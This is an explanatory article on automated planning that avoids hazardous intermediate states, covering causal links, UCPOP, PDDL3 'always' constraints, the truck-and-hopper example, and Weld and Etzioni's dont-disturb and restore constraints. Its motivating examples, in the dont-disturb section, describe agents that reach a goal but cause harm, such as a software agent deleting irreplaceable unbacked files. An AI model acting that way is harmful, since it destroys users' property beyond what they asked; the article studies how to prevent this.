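# Planning That Avoids Undesirable Intermediate States

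## States, actions and partially ordered plans

In automated planning, a branch of artificial intelligence, a program takes a description of the starting situation, a goal and a list of available actions, and returns a sequence of actions that leads from the start to the goal. Most planners evaluate a sequence by its final state. In a chemical plant, the intermediate states matter just as much, because an explosive mixture can explode even if it exists for only a minute. Planning that avoids undesirable intermediate states therefore adds an avoid condition, a logical formula that must be false in every state the plan passes through.

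*Operating procedure synthesis*, a 2002 review by Batres, Soutter and colleagues of programs that write plant procedures, describes a plant with a compressor, a heater, a methane inlet and a chlorine inlet. The goal is to have all four running. The four start-up actions reach this goal in any order, which gives 24 plans. But the heater must not be on while the compressor is off, methane and chlorine must not mix while the system is cold, and methane must not enter where chlorine already is. If the system counts as warm once the heater is on, only three of the 24 plans meet these constraints, because chlorine must come last and the compressor must come before the heater. The other 21 reach the same end state, so a planner that checks only the end state would accept them too.

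### States and actions

A state is a complete description of the world at one moment. The simplest way to write it down is as the set of facts that are true; whatever is missing from the set counts as false. The usual description of an action goes back to STRIPS (Stanford Research Institute Problem Solver), a planning system that Fikes and Nilsson presented in 1971. An action *a* has preconditions, pre(*a*), which are the facts that must be true before it can happen, and effects, which are the facts it makes true, add(*a*), and the facts it makes false, del(*a*). If the preconditions hold in state *s*, the action produces the state

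*s*′ = (*s* \ del(*a*)) ∪ add(*a*).

Everything the effects do not mention stays as it was.

In its simplest form, a plan is a sequence of actions *a*₁, …, *a*ₙ that produces the states *s*₁, …, *s*ₙ from the initial state *s*₀. It solves the problem if each action's preconditions hold in the state just before it and the goal, also a set of facts, holds in *s*ₙ. This definition constrains the intermediate states only through the preconditions, so it allows a state in which the heater runs without the compressor, as long as the next action's preconditions hold there.

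Some actions have different effects in different circumstances. A conditional effect occurs only if its own condition holds in the state before the action. Penberthy and Weld's 1992 paper *UCPOP*, on the planner of that name, uses a briefcase as an example. Moving the briefcase from home to the office also moves the paycheck, but only if the paycheck is inside. Such effects are common in industrial plants. Batres and colleagues point out that opening a valve can have many different results, depending on the state of the rest of the plant.

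Planners of this family make some strong assumptions. The planner knows the initial state completely, each action has a predictable outcome, nothing changes except through the plan's own actions, and each action is a single indivisible jump from one state to the next. Under the last of these a plan with *n* steps passes through exactly *n* + 1 states, and those are the only states that anyone can ask the planner to avoid. ("Step" here means one occurrence of an action; a plan that opens the same valve twice contains two steps.)

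### Searching through states and through unfinished plans

Forward search is the most direct way to find a plan. The planner begins in the initial state, tries the actions whose preconditions hold there, computes the resulting states and continues from those. Backward search begins with the goal, picks an action that would achieve part of it, and works out what must be true before that action. Both methods fix each action's place in the plan as soon as they pick it.

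*Automated Planning*, a set of lecture slides (Kvarnström, 2019), illustrates this problem with a robot that has to bring two crates from A to B. The robot can carry both at once, but it has fuel for only two trips between the locations. A forward planner that sends the robot off with one crate reaches a dead end and has to backtrack, perhaps many times. Most of the actions it discards were useful but in the wrong order.

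The alternative is to search through unfinished plans. The planner starts with an almost empty plan and adds steps or constraints one at a time. It can insert a new step anywhere, including between two existing steps, so it does not need to settle the whole order early. It can keep a *partially ordered plan*, which is a set of steps and only the ordering constraints it has had reason to add. A *linearization* is a complete order of the steps that satisfies those constraints. For example, a plan with steps A, B and C has two linearizations if the only constraints are that A and B both precede C. Penberthy and Weld accept a partially ordered plan as a solution only if every one of its linearizations can run from the initial state and reach the goal.

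Partial order in this sense postpones decisions. It does not allow two steps to be carried out at the same moment, because the model does not define the result of doing so.

In forward search, each new action produces a definite state, which a program can immediately check for danger. A partially ordered plan has no such current state, because what is true after a given step depends on which of the unordered steps have already happened. It can also change when the planner inserts another step earlier in the plan.

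### Causal links and threats

The planner has no states to inspect, so to make sure that preconditions will hold, it records which step supplies each one. A *causal link* has three parts: a step that makes a fact true, the fact itself, and a later step that has the fact as a precondition. For example, the link "open → vent, valve open" records that the step *open* opens the valve for the step *vent*. Once the planner adds this link, the valve has to stay open from the end of *open* to the beginning of *vent*.

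The planner adds two dummy steps, *Start* and *Finish*. *Start* has no preconditions, and its effects are the facts of the initial state. *Finish* has no effects, and its preconditions are the goal. The planner can then treat the initial facts like the effects of any other step, and achieve the goal in the same way it supplies any other precondition.

A *threat* is a step that could come between the two steps of a causal link and make the link's fact false. Suppose step P supplies fact *q* to step C. Another step T threatens this link if one of T's effects is "not *q*" and the constraints so far allow the order P, T, C. A threat has three standard remedies.

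- The planner can order T before P (demotion). T may then destroy *q*, but P makes it true again.
- It can order T after C (promotion), when C no longer needs the fact.
- If T contains a variable that still has no value, the planner can keep T away from the fact (separation). A step "close valve *v*" threatens the fact "valve 1 is open" only if *v* turns out to be valve 1, and the constraint *v* ≠ valve 1 rules that out.

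Conditional effects allow one more way to resolve a threat. In the briefcase problem, the paycheck starts inside the briefcase and must end up at home, while the briefcase must go to the office. Moving the briefcase threatens the condition that the paycheck is at home, and reordering the steps does not help. UCPOP instead adds a requirement that the paycheck be out of the briefcase when the briefcase moves, and satisfies it with a step that takes the paycheck out.

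These techniques developed over about two decades. Sacerdoti's NOAH, in the mid-1970s, searched through partial plans, and Tate's NONLIN (1977) recorded which step served which purpose. In *Planning For Conjunctive Goals*, Chapman called earlier planners of this kind "complicated, heuristic, and ill-defined". He distilled them into TWEAK, a short algorithm that he proved correct (its plans work) and complete (it can find a plan if one exists). TWEAK's central test, the modal truth criterion, determines whether a fact must be true at a given point in a partially ordered plan. TWEAK was limited to simple STRIPS-like actions, and Chapman argued that efficient general-purpose planning with richer actions was probably impossible.

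UCPOP handles conditional effects, as well as preconditions and effects that apply to every object of some kind, and Penberthy and Weld proved it sound and complete for that language. A plan in UCPOP consists of steps, constraints on variables, ordering constraints and causal links. The program repeatedly picks a precondition that has no supplier yet, chooses an existing or new step to supply it, records the causal link, and removes any threats. If a choice fails, it backtracks and tries another. It stops when every precondition has a link and no link is threatened. Search time can still grow exponentially, and the published test problems were small. The briefcase problem, for example, took eleven or twelve partial plans, depending on the encoding, and well under a second. Graphplan, a planner from later in the 1990s, was often orders of magnitude faster. UCPOP matters here because the most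 developed work on avoiding hazards in plant procedures used a planner of the same design.

### Venting a vessel

A vessel is under pressure with its bleed valve closed, and a planner must bring it to atmospheric pressure and leave the valve closed. Batres and colleagues give two reasons why this problem is hard for simple planners. The valve has to change state twice, and achieving both goals together takes more steps than the two goals need in total when achieved separately. Releasing the pressure alone takes two steps and having the valve closed takes none, because it is already closed, but achieving both takes three.

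The actions can be described as follows.

| Action | Precondition | Makes true | Makes false |
|---|---|---|---|
| open | valve closed | valve open | valve closed |
| vent | valve open | atmospheric pressure | high pressure |
| close | valve open | valve closed | valve open |

*Vent* means leaving the valve open until the pressure has fallen. *Start* supplies "high pressure" and "valve closed", and *finish* requires "atmospheric pressure" and "valve closed".

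Suppose the planner works on the pressure goal first. Only *vent* can supply atmospheric pressure, so the planner adds that step with a link to *finish*. *Vent* requires an open valve, so the planner adds *open* with a link to *vent*. *Open* requires a closed valve, which *start* supplies. The order so far is *start*, *open*, *vent*, *finish*.

The remaining condition is that the valve be closed at the end. The obvious supplier is *start*, since the valve is closed in the initial state. But that link would span the whole plan, including *open*, which makes the condition false. The planner cannot move *open* before *start* or after *finish*, and there is no variable it could constrain to avoid the conflict, so *start* cannot supply the condition.

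So the planner goes back and adds a new step, *close*, with a link to *finish*. *Close* is not yet ordered relative to *open* or *vent*, which creates two threats. First, *open* could come after *close* and leave the valve open at the end. Since nothing can follow *finish*, the planner must order *open* before *close*. Second, *close* could fall between *open* and *vent*, shutting the valve before any pressure had escaped. Since *close* can no longer come before *open*, it must come after *vent*. *Close* still needs a supplier for its precondition that the valve is open. *Open* supplies it, and no step between the two makes it false.

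| Causal link | Fact | Threatening step | Ordering that removes the threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| start → open | valve closed | none | |
| open → vent | valve open | close | vent before close |
| vent → finish | atmospheric pressure | none | |
| close → finish | valve closed | open | open before close |
| open → close | valve open | none | |

The only remaining linearization is open, vent, close. The vessel passes from high pressure with the valve closed to high pressure with the valve open, then to atmospheric pressure with the valve open, and finally to atmospheric pressure with the valve closed. The planner found the correct order by protecting five facts, one at a time, without ever computing these states.

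### What causal links do not cover

The same bookkeeping does not prevent the heater from running without the compressor. Suppose *start compressor* requires only that the compressor is off, and *start heater* only that the heater is off. The initial state satisfies both preconditions, and the two steps achieve the two goals. Neither step undoes anything the other requires or achieves, so there are no threats. UCPOP would therefore return the plan as finished, with the two steps unordered. In one of the plan's two linearizations, the heater starts first and runs without the compressor.

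No causal link is broken in that state. "Heater on" is true, as the link from *start heater* to *finish* requires, and "compressor off" is true, as the link from the initial state to *start compressor* requires. The state is dangerous because both facts are true at once, but no step has that combination, or its absence, as a precondition. Kvarnström notes in passing that a step can threaten only a causal link, so the planner has nothing to repair where there is no link.

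Making "compressor on" a precondition of *start heater* would put the two steps in the right order, but the new causal link would end when the heater starts. A later step that stopped the compressor while the heater was still on would threaten no link. Stopping the compressor would therefore need its own precondition, as would every other action that could complete the forbidden combination. The modeler would have to find all these actions by hand for each hazard and check them again whenever someone adds an action.

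## What it means for a plan to avoid a state

A modeler can describe the danger once and require every plan to avoid it, instead of giving every action its own safety preconditions. *Classical Planning with Avoid Conditions* (Steinmetz, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2022) defines this requirement exactly. An avoid condition φ is any formula that combines facts with "and", "or" and "not". For the heater and compressor, φ is "heater on and compressor off". A state in which φ is true is a *hazardous state*. Besides physical dangers, φ can describe states that the user considers too risky, or states from which the user already knows that the goal cannot be reached.

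A plan that produces the states *s*₀, *s*₁, …, *s*ₙ avoids φ if

φ is false in *s*ᵢ for every *i* from 0 to *n*.

This range includes both the initial state and the final state. The plan must still meet the ordinary requirements on preconditions and the goal.

A partially ordered plan avoids φ if every one of its linearizations does, because whoever carries out the plan may choose any of them. The three safe start-up orders in the chlorine example are the linearizations of a single plan with three ordering constraints: compressor before heater, heater before chlorine, and methane before chlorine. Without the first constraint, the plan has eight linearizations. In five of them the heater runs while the compressor is off, so the plan is unacceptable even though the other three are safe.

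### "Always" in PDDL3

Researchers usually write planning problems in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language. Its early versions evaluated a goal only in the final state. Gerevini and Long (2005), in *Plan Constraints and Preferences in PDDL3*, extended the language so that a goal can describe the whole sequence of states, which they call a trajectory. One of the new operators is *always*. For a formula ψ,

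(always ψ) holds for *s*₀, …, *s*ₙ if and only if ψ is true in *s*ᵢ for every *i* from 0 to *n*.

The PDDL3 constraint (always (not φ)) requires φ to be false in every state, so it accepts the same plans as the definition above. An ordinary goal *G* becomes (at end *G*), which applies only to the final state, *s*ₙ. Gerevini and Long let modelers put such constraints in the domain description as well as in individual problems, because some are safety conditions that every plan for the domain must satisfy.

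For most goals, a plan that falls short may still succeed if more steps are added at the end. This does not work for *always*, because once a sequence of states has passed through a hazardous state, no continuation can make it acceptable. Only a change earlier in the plan can help.

### The name "goals of prevention"

The phrase "goals of prevention" comes from the title of a 1996 workshop paper by James Soutter and Paul Chung, *Partial Order Planning with Goals of Prevention*. Both were working on automatic procedures for chemical plants. Soutter's doctoral thesis, *An integrated architecture for operating procedure synthesis* (1996), divided that problem into planning, safety and valve sequencing. Soutter and Chung call the avoid conditions in their Chemical Engineering Planner (CEP) "restrictions".

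The idea is older than the phrase. Batres and colleagues describe a 1987 planner by Fusillo and Powers that stored formulas called "global constraints" and treated a state as unsafe if any of them was true in it. *Prevention Techniques for a Temporal Planner* (Hogge, 1988) used the term "negative goals" for facts that the planner should prevent. A negative goal can apply for a limited period, such as while the planner pursues a particular goal, and the fact may become true before or after that period. An avoid condition is a negative goal that applies throughout the plan.

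### The truck-and-hopper problem

Batres and colleagues give a small example in which avoiding hazards changes the whole plan. A hopper full of gravel hangs over a loading bay. At the start, the first truck is in the bay under the open hopper, and the second truck is away. The goal is for the trucks to have swapped places, with the hopper open. The two trucks must never be in the bay together, and the hopper must never be open over an empty bay.

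Three yes/no facts describe the situation, which gives eight possible states.

| First truck in bay | Second truck in bay | Hopper open | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | no | yes | safe (start) |
| yes | no | no | safe |
| no | no | no | safe |
| no | yes | no | safe |
| no | yes | yes | safe (goal) |
| no | no | yes | hazardous: open over an empty bay |
| yes | yes | no | hazardous: two trucks in the bay |
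| yes | yes | yes | hazardous: two trucks in the bay |

Each action moves one truck into or out of the bay, or opens or closes the hopper, and so changes exactly one fact. The start and the goal differ in two facts, so two steps are enough without avoid conditions. But both two-step plans pass through a hazardous state. If the first truck leaves before the second enters, gravel falls into an empty bay, and if the second enters first, both trucks are in the bay at once.

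The five safe states form a single path from the start to the goal, in the order of the first five rows of the table. At the start, moving either truck creates a hazard, so the only safe action is to close the hopper. The second truck still cannot enter while the first is in the bay, so the only way forward is for the first truck to leave. Once the bay is empty, opening the hopper would be hazardous and bringing the first truck back would only undo the last step, so the second truck has to enter. Then the hopper can open, which completes the shortest safe plan in four steps.

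Two of these steps operate the hopper, although it is open at both the start and the goal. Batres and colleagues point out that comparing the start with the goal does not show that the hopper has to move.

### How avoid conditions differ from similar requirements

A final goal cannot replace the avoid condition, because the goal state in this problem is already safe. Adding "the bay is not empty while the hopper is open" to the goal would change nothing. The plan in which the first truck leaves and the second then enters would still pass, because the gravel falls on the floor between the two steps, before the final state. A planner must also achieve the goal, since an empty plan avoids every hazard here but does not achieve it.

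Preconditions have the same weakness here as with the heater and compressor. Requiring a truck to be in the bay before the hopper can open doesn't prevent the first truck from driving away while the hopper is open. To rule out all the hazards, the modeler would have to let a truck enter only if the other is away and leave only if the hopper is closed, and let the hopper open only if a truck is in the bay. Five of the six possible actions, all except closing the hopper, would need an additional precondition.

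A mechanical alternative, used by Steinmetz and colleagues, is to add "not φ" to the preconditions of every action and to the goal. In a plan with *n* actions, the preconditions then rule out φ in *s*₀ to *s*ₙ₋₁, and the goal rules it out in *s*ₙ, so the resulting problem has exactly the plans that avoid φ. But they consider it easier and more natural to state the condition directly, and the translation often worked poorly in their experiments.

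A causal link protects a fact only between two steps, whereas an avoid condition applies from the initial state to the final one. The two can conflict, as in the truck problem. "Hopper open" is true at the start and required at the end, so a planner like UCPOP could begin by linking that fact from *start* to *finish*. If the first truck then leaves and the second enters with the hopper still open, the plan preserves the link but is hazardous. Every safe plan has to close the hopper, which breaks the link.

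Constraints can also restrict a plan's actions instead of its states. Bonassi, Gerevini and Scala (2023) developed such constraints in *Planning with Qualitative Action-Trajectory Constraints in PDDL*. In the truck example, simply banning an action would be too strict or too weak, depending on the action. Driving the first truck away is dangerous while the hopper is open but safe once it is closed, and banning it altogether would make the goal unreachable. Banning "open hopper" would not prevent the hopper from being open over an empty bay, because the hopper starts open.

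Some safety rules concern events, however. In the methane and chlorine example, methane must not enter where chlorine already is. Either order produces a mixture of both gases, so an avoid condition about the mixture cannot distinguish the permitted order from the forbidden one. The modeler could instead forbid the state "chlorine on and methane off", because every start-up plan that adds methane to chlorine passes through it. This condition is slightly stricter than the original rule, since it also forbids running chlorine alone when no methane will follow.

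Finally, an avoid condition differs from a preference. PDDL3 lets a user mark (always (not φ)) as a preference, which a plan may violate for a penalty. Suppose each step in the truck problem costs 1 and the penalty is 1. The four-step safe plan costs 4 and the two-step hazardous plan costs 3, including the penalty, so a cost-minimizing planner chooses the hazardous plan. With a penalty of 3, the safe plan has the lower cost, but that penalty would be too low in any problem where the safe plan is more than three steps longer than the hazardous one.

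PDDL3 preferences also don't measure how badly a plan violates them. Gerevini and Long count only whether each preference is satisfied, so a plan that passes through ten hazardous states receives the same penalty as a plan that passes through one. After the first violation, the penalty no longer steers the planner away from φ. A hard avoid condition rules out any plan that passes through a hazardous state, however well the plan scores otherwise.

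### Difficult cases

Sometimes no plan can avoid φ. Suppose the hopper in the truck problem has jammed open. The initial state is safe, but the only remaining actions are to drive the first truck away or bring in the second, and both lead immediately to a hazardous state. The initial state is then a *trap*, a safe state from which the goal cannot be reached without passing through a hazardous one. Under the definition, the planner should report that no plan exists rather than return the least dangerous sequence of actions.

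That answer can be useful to an engineer. Soutter notes that some problems in a plant's design remain hidden until someone works out the operating procedure, by which time they are expensive to fix. If a planner proves that no safe procedure exists, it may have found such a problem early. The conclusion holds only for the plant as modeled, and only if the planner has ruled out every possible plan rather than stopped after an incomplete search.

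A goal can be reachable under either of two avoid conditions alone but unreachable under both. Suppose the hopper no longer matters and there are only two rules: the bay must never hold both trucks, and it must never be empty. If only the first rule applies, the first truck can leave before the second enters, and if only the second applies, the second truck can enter before the first leaves. The exchange is impossible under both rules because the bay starts with one truck and each movement adds or removes one, so the first movement must leave either two trucks or none.

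The planner has to examine the possible sequences of states to find this problem, because comparing the two formulas would not reveal it. Avoiding φ₁ and φ₂ is the same as avoiding the single condition "φ₁ or φ₂", and both the start and the goal satisfy that requirement. But no sequence works, because the available actions can move only one truck at a time.

Harm from doing nothing is harder to capture. In the basic model, only the plan's actions change the state. If the initial state is safe and already satisfies the goal, the empty plan is acceptable, as if that state would last forever. The goal state of the truck problem has this weakness. The second truck stands under an open hopper, and in reality the truck would eventually overflow. The avoid condition cannot rule this out, because the three facts do not describe how full the truck is and the sequence of states ends as soon as the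 hopper opens.

PDDL can represent some changes that happen without an action. A *timed initial literal* is a fact that becomes true or false at a set time, regardless of the plan. Gerevini and Long combine such facts with *always* to require a condition during a particular period. A modeler could require the hopper to be closed from the tenth minute until the fifteenth in the same way. This helps if the time of the danger is known in advance. It does not cover an overflow after the plan ends, unless the modeler extends the problem beyond that point, for example by making a full truck and a closed hopper the goal.

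The definition is least helpful when φ is already true at the start. Suppose the hopper is open over an empty bay and the second truck is waiting outside. An operator could close the hopper, bring in the truck and open the hopper again. The definition rules out this plan and every other, including the empty one, because *s*₀ is hazardous. *Two Constraint Compilation Methods for Lifted Planning* (Mantenoglou, Bonassi and colleagues, 2025) describes programs that translate constrained problems into ordinary ones. The programs first check whether any *always* constraint is false in the initial state. If one is, they report that the problem is unsolvable, since no later action can undo the violation.

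This follows from the definition, but it means that a planner cannot help when an operator most urgently needs a way out. One remedy is to exempt *s*₀ and require φ to be false from *s*₁ onward, which would allow the operator's plan. If leaving the hazard takes several steps, the modeler can use PDDL3's *at-most-once* operator, which permits φ to be true during one unbroken stretch of the plan. Because φ is true at the start, that stretch begins there, and the plan cannot return to a hazardous state after leaving it. The modeler must also add "not φ" to the goal, or the plan could remain in the hazard until the end.

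## Prohibitions measured from the starting state

A plan that begins in a hazardous state can still be acceptable if the constraint forbids only new violations. Weld and Etzioni (1994), in *The First Law of Robotics (a call to arms)*, define such a constraint and build it into a UCPOP-style planner. The title refers to Isaac Asimov's fictional law that a robot may not injure a human being, even when ordered to. In the paper's examples, agents achieve their goals but cause harm or create hazards along the way. A construction robot fills a pothole but leaves its steamroller and an oil slick on a busy highway. A software agent, told to bring disk use below 90%, deletes irreplaceable files that have no backup.

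### Dont-disturb

The constraint *dont-disturb*(*C*) takes a logical sentence *C*, which may contain variables. To protect files without a backup, the user can write

dont-disturb(*f* is on tape or *f* is a file).

The variable *f* stands for any object, so the constraint applies to each file separately. Let *C*θ be the sentence with particular objects in place of its variables. A plan that produces the states *s*₀, …, *s*ₙ satisfies dont-disturb(*C*) if, for every *j* from 1 to *n* and every θ,

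if *C*θ is true in *s*₀, then *C*θ is true in *s*ⱼ.

A partially ordered plan must satisfy this in every linearization.

If *C* has no variables and is true at the start, dont-disturb(*C*) accepts the same plans as the avoid condition "not *C*". If *C* is false at the start, dont-disturb(*C*) rules out no plans, so an operator who finds the hopper open over an empty bay can correct it. When *C* has variables, the exemption covers only the objects that already violate *C*. Weld and Etzioni give the example of a user, Gore, whose files should all be read-protected. If one of the files is already readable, the agent can leave it that way, but it must not make another readable.

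The exemption lasts for the whole plan, even if *C* becomes true and then false again. Suppose *C* is "heater off or compressor on", and the heater is running without the compressor at the start. One step starts the compressor, and a later step stops it while the heater is still on, so the hazard returns. The formula allows this because *C* was false in *s*₀. But the paper also informally describes the constraint as satisfied "if none of the actions make *C* false", and stopping the compressor does make *C* false.

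Each version suits some cases. A temporary file that the agent creates during the plan does not exist at the start and is not on tape, so the formula lets the agent delete it afterwards. The informal version would force the agent to keep the file or back it up. For the heater, the informal version is safer. In effect, it requires that whenever *C*θ is true in one state, it is also true in the next. A plan may then start in a hazard but cannot return to it after leaving.

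### Why the constraints cannot contradict one another

Ordinary constraints on behavior can conflict. For example, no plan can keep a valve both open and closed throughout. Weld and Etzioni point out that no program can detect every such conflict if the logical language is rich enough. But any set of dont-disturb constraints is consistent, because a plan that changes nothing satisfies all of them. If the valve starts open, dont-disturb(valve open) requires it to stay open, and dont-disturb(valve closed) has no effect.

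The constraints can still conflict with the goal. For example, the truck swap remains impossible if dont-disturb constraints forbid the bay from being empty or holding two trucks at once.

Weld and Etzioni illustrate consistency with the contradictory constraint dont-disturb(*P*(*x*) ∧ ¬*P*(*x*)), where ∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not". "*P* and not *P*" is false in every state, including *s*₀, so the constraint protects nothing and every plan satisfies it, although Weld and Etzioni claim that it forbids the agent to change the truth value of *P* for any object. To freeze *P*, the user needs two separate constraints, dont-disturb(*P*(*x*)) to protect the instances that start true and dont-disturb(¬*P*(*x*)) to protect those that start false.

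The same issue affects more ordinary sentences. Suppose *C* is "guard closed and alarm on", and the alarm is off at the start. *C* is then false in *s*₀, so the formula lets the agent open the guard. The planning algorithm, however, rejects the action because opening the guard makes *C* false whether or not the alarm is on. This may explain the claim about *P* and not *P*, which fits the algorithm better than the formula.

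### Testing each new action

The planner tests each action before adding it to the plan. For every dont-disturb constraint *C* and every effect *E* of the action, it computes violation(*E*, *C*), a formula for when the effect would break the constraint. If *E* is "not *P*" and *C* is "*P* or *Q*", the result is "not *Q*", because making *P* false breaks the constraint only when *Q* is false. A result of "false" means no conflict is possible, and "true" means the effect always breaks the constraint. Unless the result is "false", the planner has to choose one of four responses.

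| Response | When it is available | What the planner does |
|---|---|---|
| Disavow | The effect is already true in the initial state | Adds the action unchanged |
| Confront | The effect is conditional | Adds the action and a subgoal that makes the effect's condition false beforehand |
| Evade | The violation formula can be false after the action | Adds the action and a subgoal that ensures this |
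| Refuse | Always | Rejects the action and backtracks |

Confrontation, UCPOP's method for the briefcase problem, can also enforce dont-disturb constraints. If the user writes dont-disturb(paycheck at home), the agent can still take the briefcase to the office, as long as it removes the paycheck first.

Evasion also requires *regression*, which computes what must be true before an action for a given formula to be true after it. The planner needs it because the violation formula must be false after the action, but subgoals can only be set for the time before the action.

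In the disk example, the agent considers deleting paper.tex, which has the effect that paper.tex is no longer a file. The constraint requires paper.tex to be on tape or to be a file, so the violation formula is "paper.tex is not on tape". The agent cannot disavow the effect, since the file exists at the start, and it cannot confront it, since the deletion is unconditional. It can evade the violation by ensuring that paper.tex is on tape after the deletion. Deleting the file does not change what is on the tape, so regression gives the subgoal "paper.tex is on tape" before the deletion. The agent can achieve this by adding a step that archives the file. If it cannot archive the file, it must refuse the action and look for another way to free space.

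The rule for disavowing is too permissive when a constraint contains "or". Suppose the user also wants a blank tape at the end. The agent archives paper.tex, deletes it from the disk and then considers erasing the tape. Erasing it makes "paper.tex is on tape" false, as it was at the start, so the rule lets the agent disavow the effect. The plan destroys both copies and breaks the constraint. To prevent this, the planner should disavow an effect only if the whole constraint was false for that object at the start.

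The test is fast. Each call to the violation function takes time proportional to *e* × *c*, where *e* is the number of facts in the action's effects and *c* is the size of the constraint in a standard logical form. Refusing takes constant time, disavowing takes time linear in the size of the initial state, and confronting takes time linear in the size of the effect's condition. Evading takes as long as regression.

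The number of unfinished plans the planner will have to examine is harder to predict. Refusing an action removes a branch of the search, which may save time, but it may also remove every short solution, so that the planner searches much deeper or never stops. Confronting and evading add subgoals. If an action contains a variable that has no value yet, the test can report a conflict that a later choice would have removed. The planner remains safe but may miss a valid plan. Weld and Etzioni believe that avoiding such omissions would take exponential time in the worst case.

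### Restore

Some facts can change during the plan as long as they are back to normal at the end. The constraint *restore*(*C*) covers these cases. A plan with goal *G* satisfies it if, for every θ,

if *C*θ is true in *s*₀, then either *C*θ is true in *s*ₙ or *G* implies that *C*θ is false.

For example, restore(*f* is compressed) lets the agent decompress a file to print it, as long as it compresses the file again afterwards. The agent does not have to compress files that were uncompressed at the start. In the truck problem, restore(hopper open) would permit the safe four-step plan, while dont-disturb(hopper open) would forbid it, because the hopper has to be closed during part of the plan.

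The planner handles these constraints in two phases. It first finds a plan that achieves the goal and satisfies every dont-disturb constraint, ignoring the restore constraints. It then runs the violation test on each action in the plan against each restore constraint, and adds a cleanup goal for every fact that was true at the start and may have changed. If it cannot achieve a cleanup goal, it drops that goal and tries the next. It also tests the cleanup steps, since wiping a countertop can drop crumbs on a clean floor. In that case, the planner can add a step to sweep the floor or to catch the crumbs as they fall.

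This procedure can fail even when a tidy plan exists. Suppose two actions would each achieve the goal, but one makes a mess that nothing can clean up. If the planner chooses that action in the first phase, the second phase cannot undo the damage. Letting the planner revise the first phase would solve the problem, but the planner might then have to search through every way of achieving the goal.

Weld and Etzioni did not encounter this failure in the cases they examined. They give two reasons: most actions in software and in kitchens are reversible, and, they conjecture, a planner can usually achieve cleanup goals in any order without undoing earlier ones. If both conditions hold, the extra work grows only linearly with the length of the main plan. Neither condition is guaranteed, and the first fails whenever a plan uses something up; in their example, making an omelet requires breaking eggs.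 They suggest adding a constraint to limit the use of valuable resources, but finding the most economical plan could again mean examining every plan.

### Strict priority or trade-offs

Dont-disturb outranks the user's order, which outranks restore. If the agent can free disk space only by deleting files without a backup, it must refuse the order. If the only way to carry out the order leaves a file uncompressed, the agent carries it out anyway. The formula for restore is narrower than this rule, since it excuses the uncompressed file only if the goal itself requires the file to be uncompressed. Otherwise, the plan is untidy under the formula, though the agent should still proceed under the ranking.

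Under a strict ranking, no benefit can justify even a minor violation. If deleting one worthless draft were the only way to keep a hospital's server running, the agent would have to let the server fail. Because cleanup goals rank lowest, the agent could also leave thousands of files uncompressed to carry out a trivial request. When two cleanup goals conflict, the order in which the planner works may decide which one goes unmet, since the constraints do not specify which failure is worse.

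A utility function avoids these results by assigning a value to each outcome, so the agent can weigh the draft against the server. With ranked preferences, a simpler alternative, the user lists outcomes from better to worse without assigning numbers. Weld and Etzioni concede that such models can express more than their constraints can, but object that they require too much computation. With a utility function, the agent has to find the best plan instead of any acceptable one, and in the worst case it must examine every plan. Weld and Etzioni also considered having the agent prove in a general temporal logic that each action is harmless, but rejected that as intractable too.

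This argument is about speed and does not show that the agent should let the server fail. The paper also leaves open whether a faster way to handle trade-offs exists. A better reason for strict priority is that it keeps the agent's behavior from depending on a correctly set penalty. In the truck problem, too low a penalty made the hazardous plan score best. Strict priority is therefore easier to defend for preventing severe harms, which no one wants the agent to trade for convenience, than for protecting every file on a disk.

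The two approaches can also work together. In *Revisiting Asimov's First Law*, Pynadath and Tambe (2002) use a Markov decision process, a model in which actions have uncertain outcomes and the agent maximizes its expected reward. They add four types of safety constraints that forbid or require certain behaviors, and modify the standard algorithms so that the agent maximizes reward only within those limits. They prove the method correct and report results from a real deployment.

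Asimov's law also forbids a robot to let people come to harm through inaction. Weld and Etzioni consider extending their constraints to other people's actions, so that the agent would prevent a user's violations or clean up after them. They see several problems with this. The agent does not know what the other person is trying to achieve, so it might tidy up while that person is still working. It might also neglect useful work to keep looking for dangers it could prevent.

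### Side effects that no one listed

Dont-disturb and restore protect only what the user thinks to mention. *Planning to Avoid Side Effects* (Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues, 2022) addresses harm that the goal does not mention, such as a robot breaking a vase that no one told it to protect. The paper defines a side effect as any change that the goal does not call for, and proposes three ways to measure side effects.

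The simplest measure is the number of facts that differ between the initial and final states, excluding changes the goal requires. A *fluent-preserving* plan achieves the goal with the fewest such changes ("fluent" is a planning term for a fact that can change). This is close to placing a restore constraint on every fact and its negation and breaking as few as possible. The count treats all changes alike, although a broken vase usually matters more than a moved chair. The modeler could give some facts more weight, but would then have to decide in advance which ones matter.

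The other two measures concern the plan's effects on other agents that act afterwards. A plan has a *goal side effect* if another agent could have achieved some goal from the starting state but can no longer do so from the final state. It has a *policy side effect* if a particular policy (a rule that selects an action for each state) would have reached the goal from the starting state but no longer does so from the final state, even if the agent could find another policy that works. Like dont-disturb, both measures use the starting state as a baseline, so that goals already out of reach do not count against the plan.

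In Klassen and colleagues' test problem, a robot truck has to cross a grid to reach a factory. It leaves oil in every cell it touches, and animals cannot enter oily cells. A beaver may want to reach a tree or some wood, and a raccoon may want to reach a fountain. If the truck takes the direct route, it blocks all three goals. But it can clean up to three cells, and if it chooses them well, the beaver can still reach the tree and the raccoon can still reach the fountain. This plan has one goal side effect, because the beaver cannot reach the wood, and two policy side effects, because the raccoon also has to take a different route.

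The planner needs a weighted list of the goals or policies to preserve. A goal's weight can be the probability that the next agent will pursue it, in which case the best plan is the one most likely to leave the next agent's goal achievable. A weight can also reflect how important it is to keep an option open, even if no one is likely to use it.

### Turning side effects into costs

Klassen and colleagues translate each problem into one with action costs, which an existing planner can minimize.

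1. The planner achieves the original goal with the original actions, which cost nothing.
2. A special action, *end*, becomes available. After it, the original actions are no longer allowed.
3. For every fact outside the goal, the planner must add one of two bookkeeping actions. "Unchanged" is free but requires the fact to have its initial value. "Changed" costs 1 and requires the fact to have a different value.

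The cost of the whole plan is therefore the number of changed facts.

For policies, the translation starts with a plan that another agent might follow. It regresses that agent's goal through the last action, the last two actions and so on, to find the conditions under which the rest of the plan would still succeed. If any of these conditions holds after *end*, the planner can record the policy as preserved without penalty. Otherwise it incurs a penalty equal to the policy's weight.

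Goals take more work, since the planner must find out whether the other agent has any plan that achieves them. Once the main goal is achieved, the translated problem stores a copy of the state. The planner then acts as each other agent in turn, tries to reach that agent's goal and resets the state to the copy before the next attempt. It can skip a goal, which adds the goal's weight to the total cost. Klassen and colleagues prove in a technical appendix that the lowest-cost solutions to all three translated problems correspond to the plans with the lowest side effect scores.

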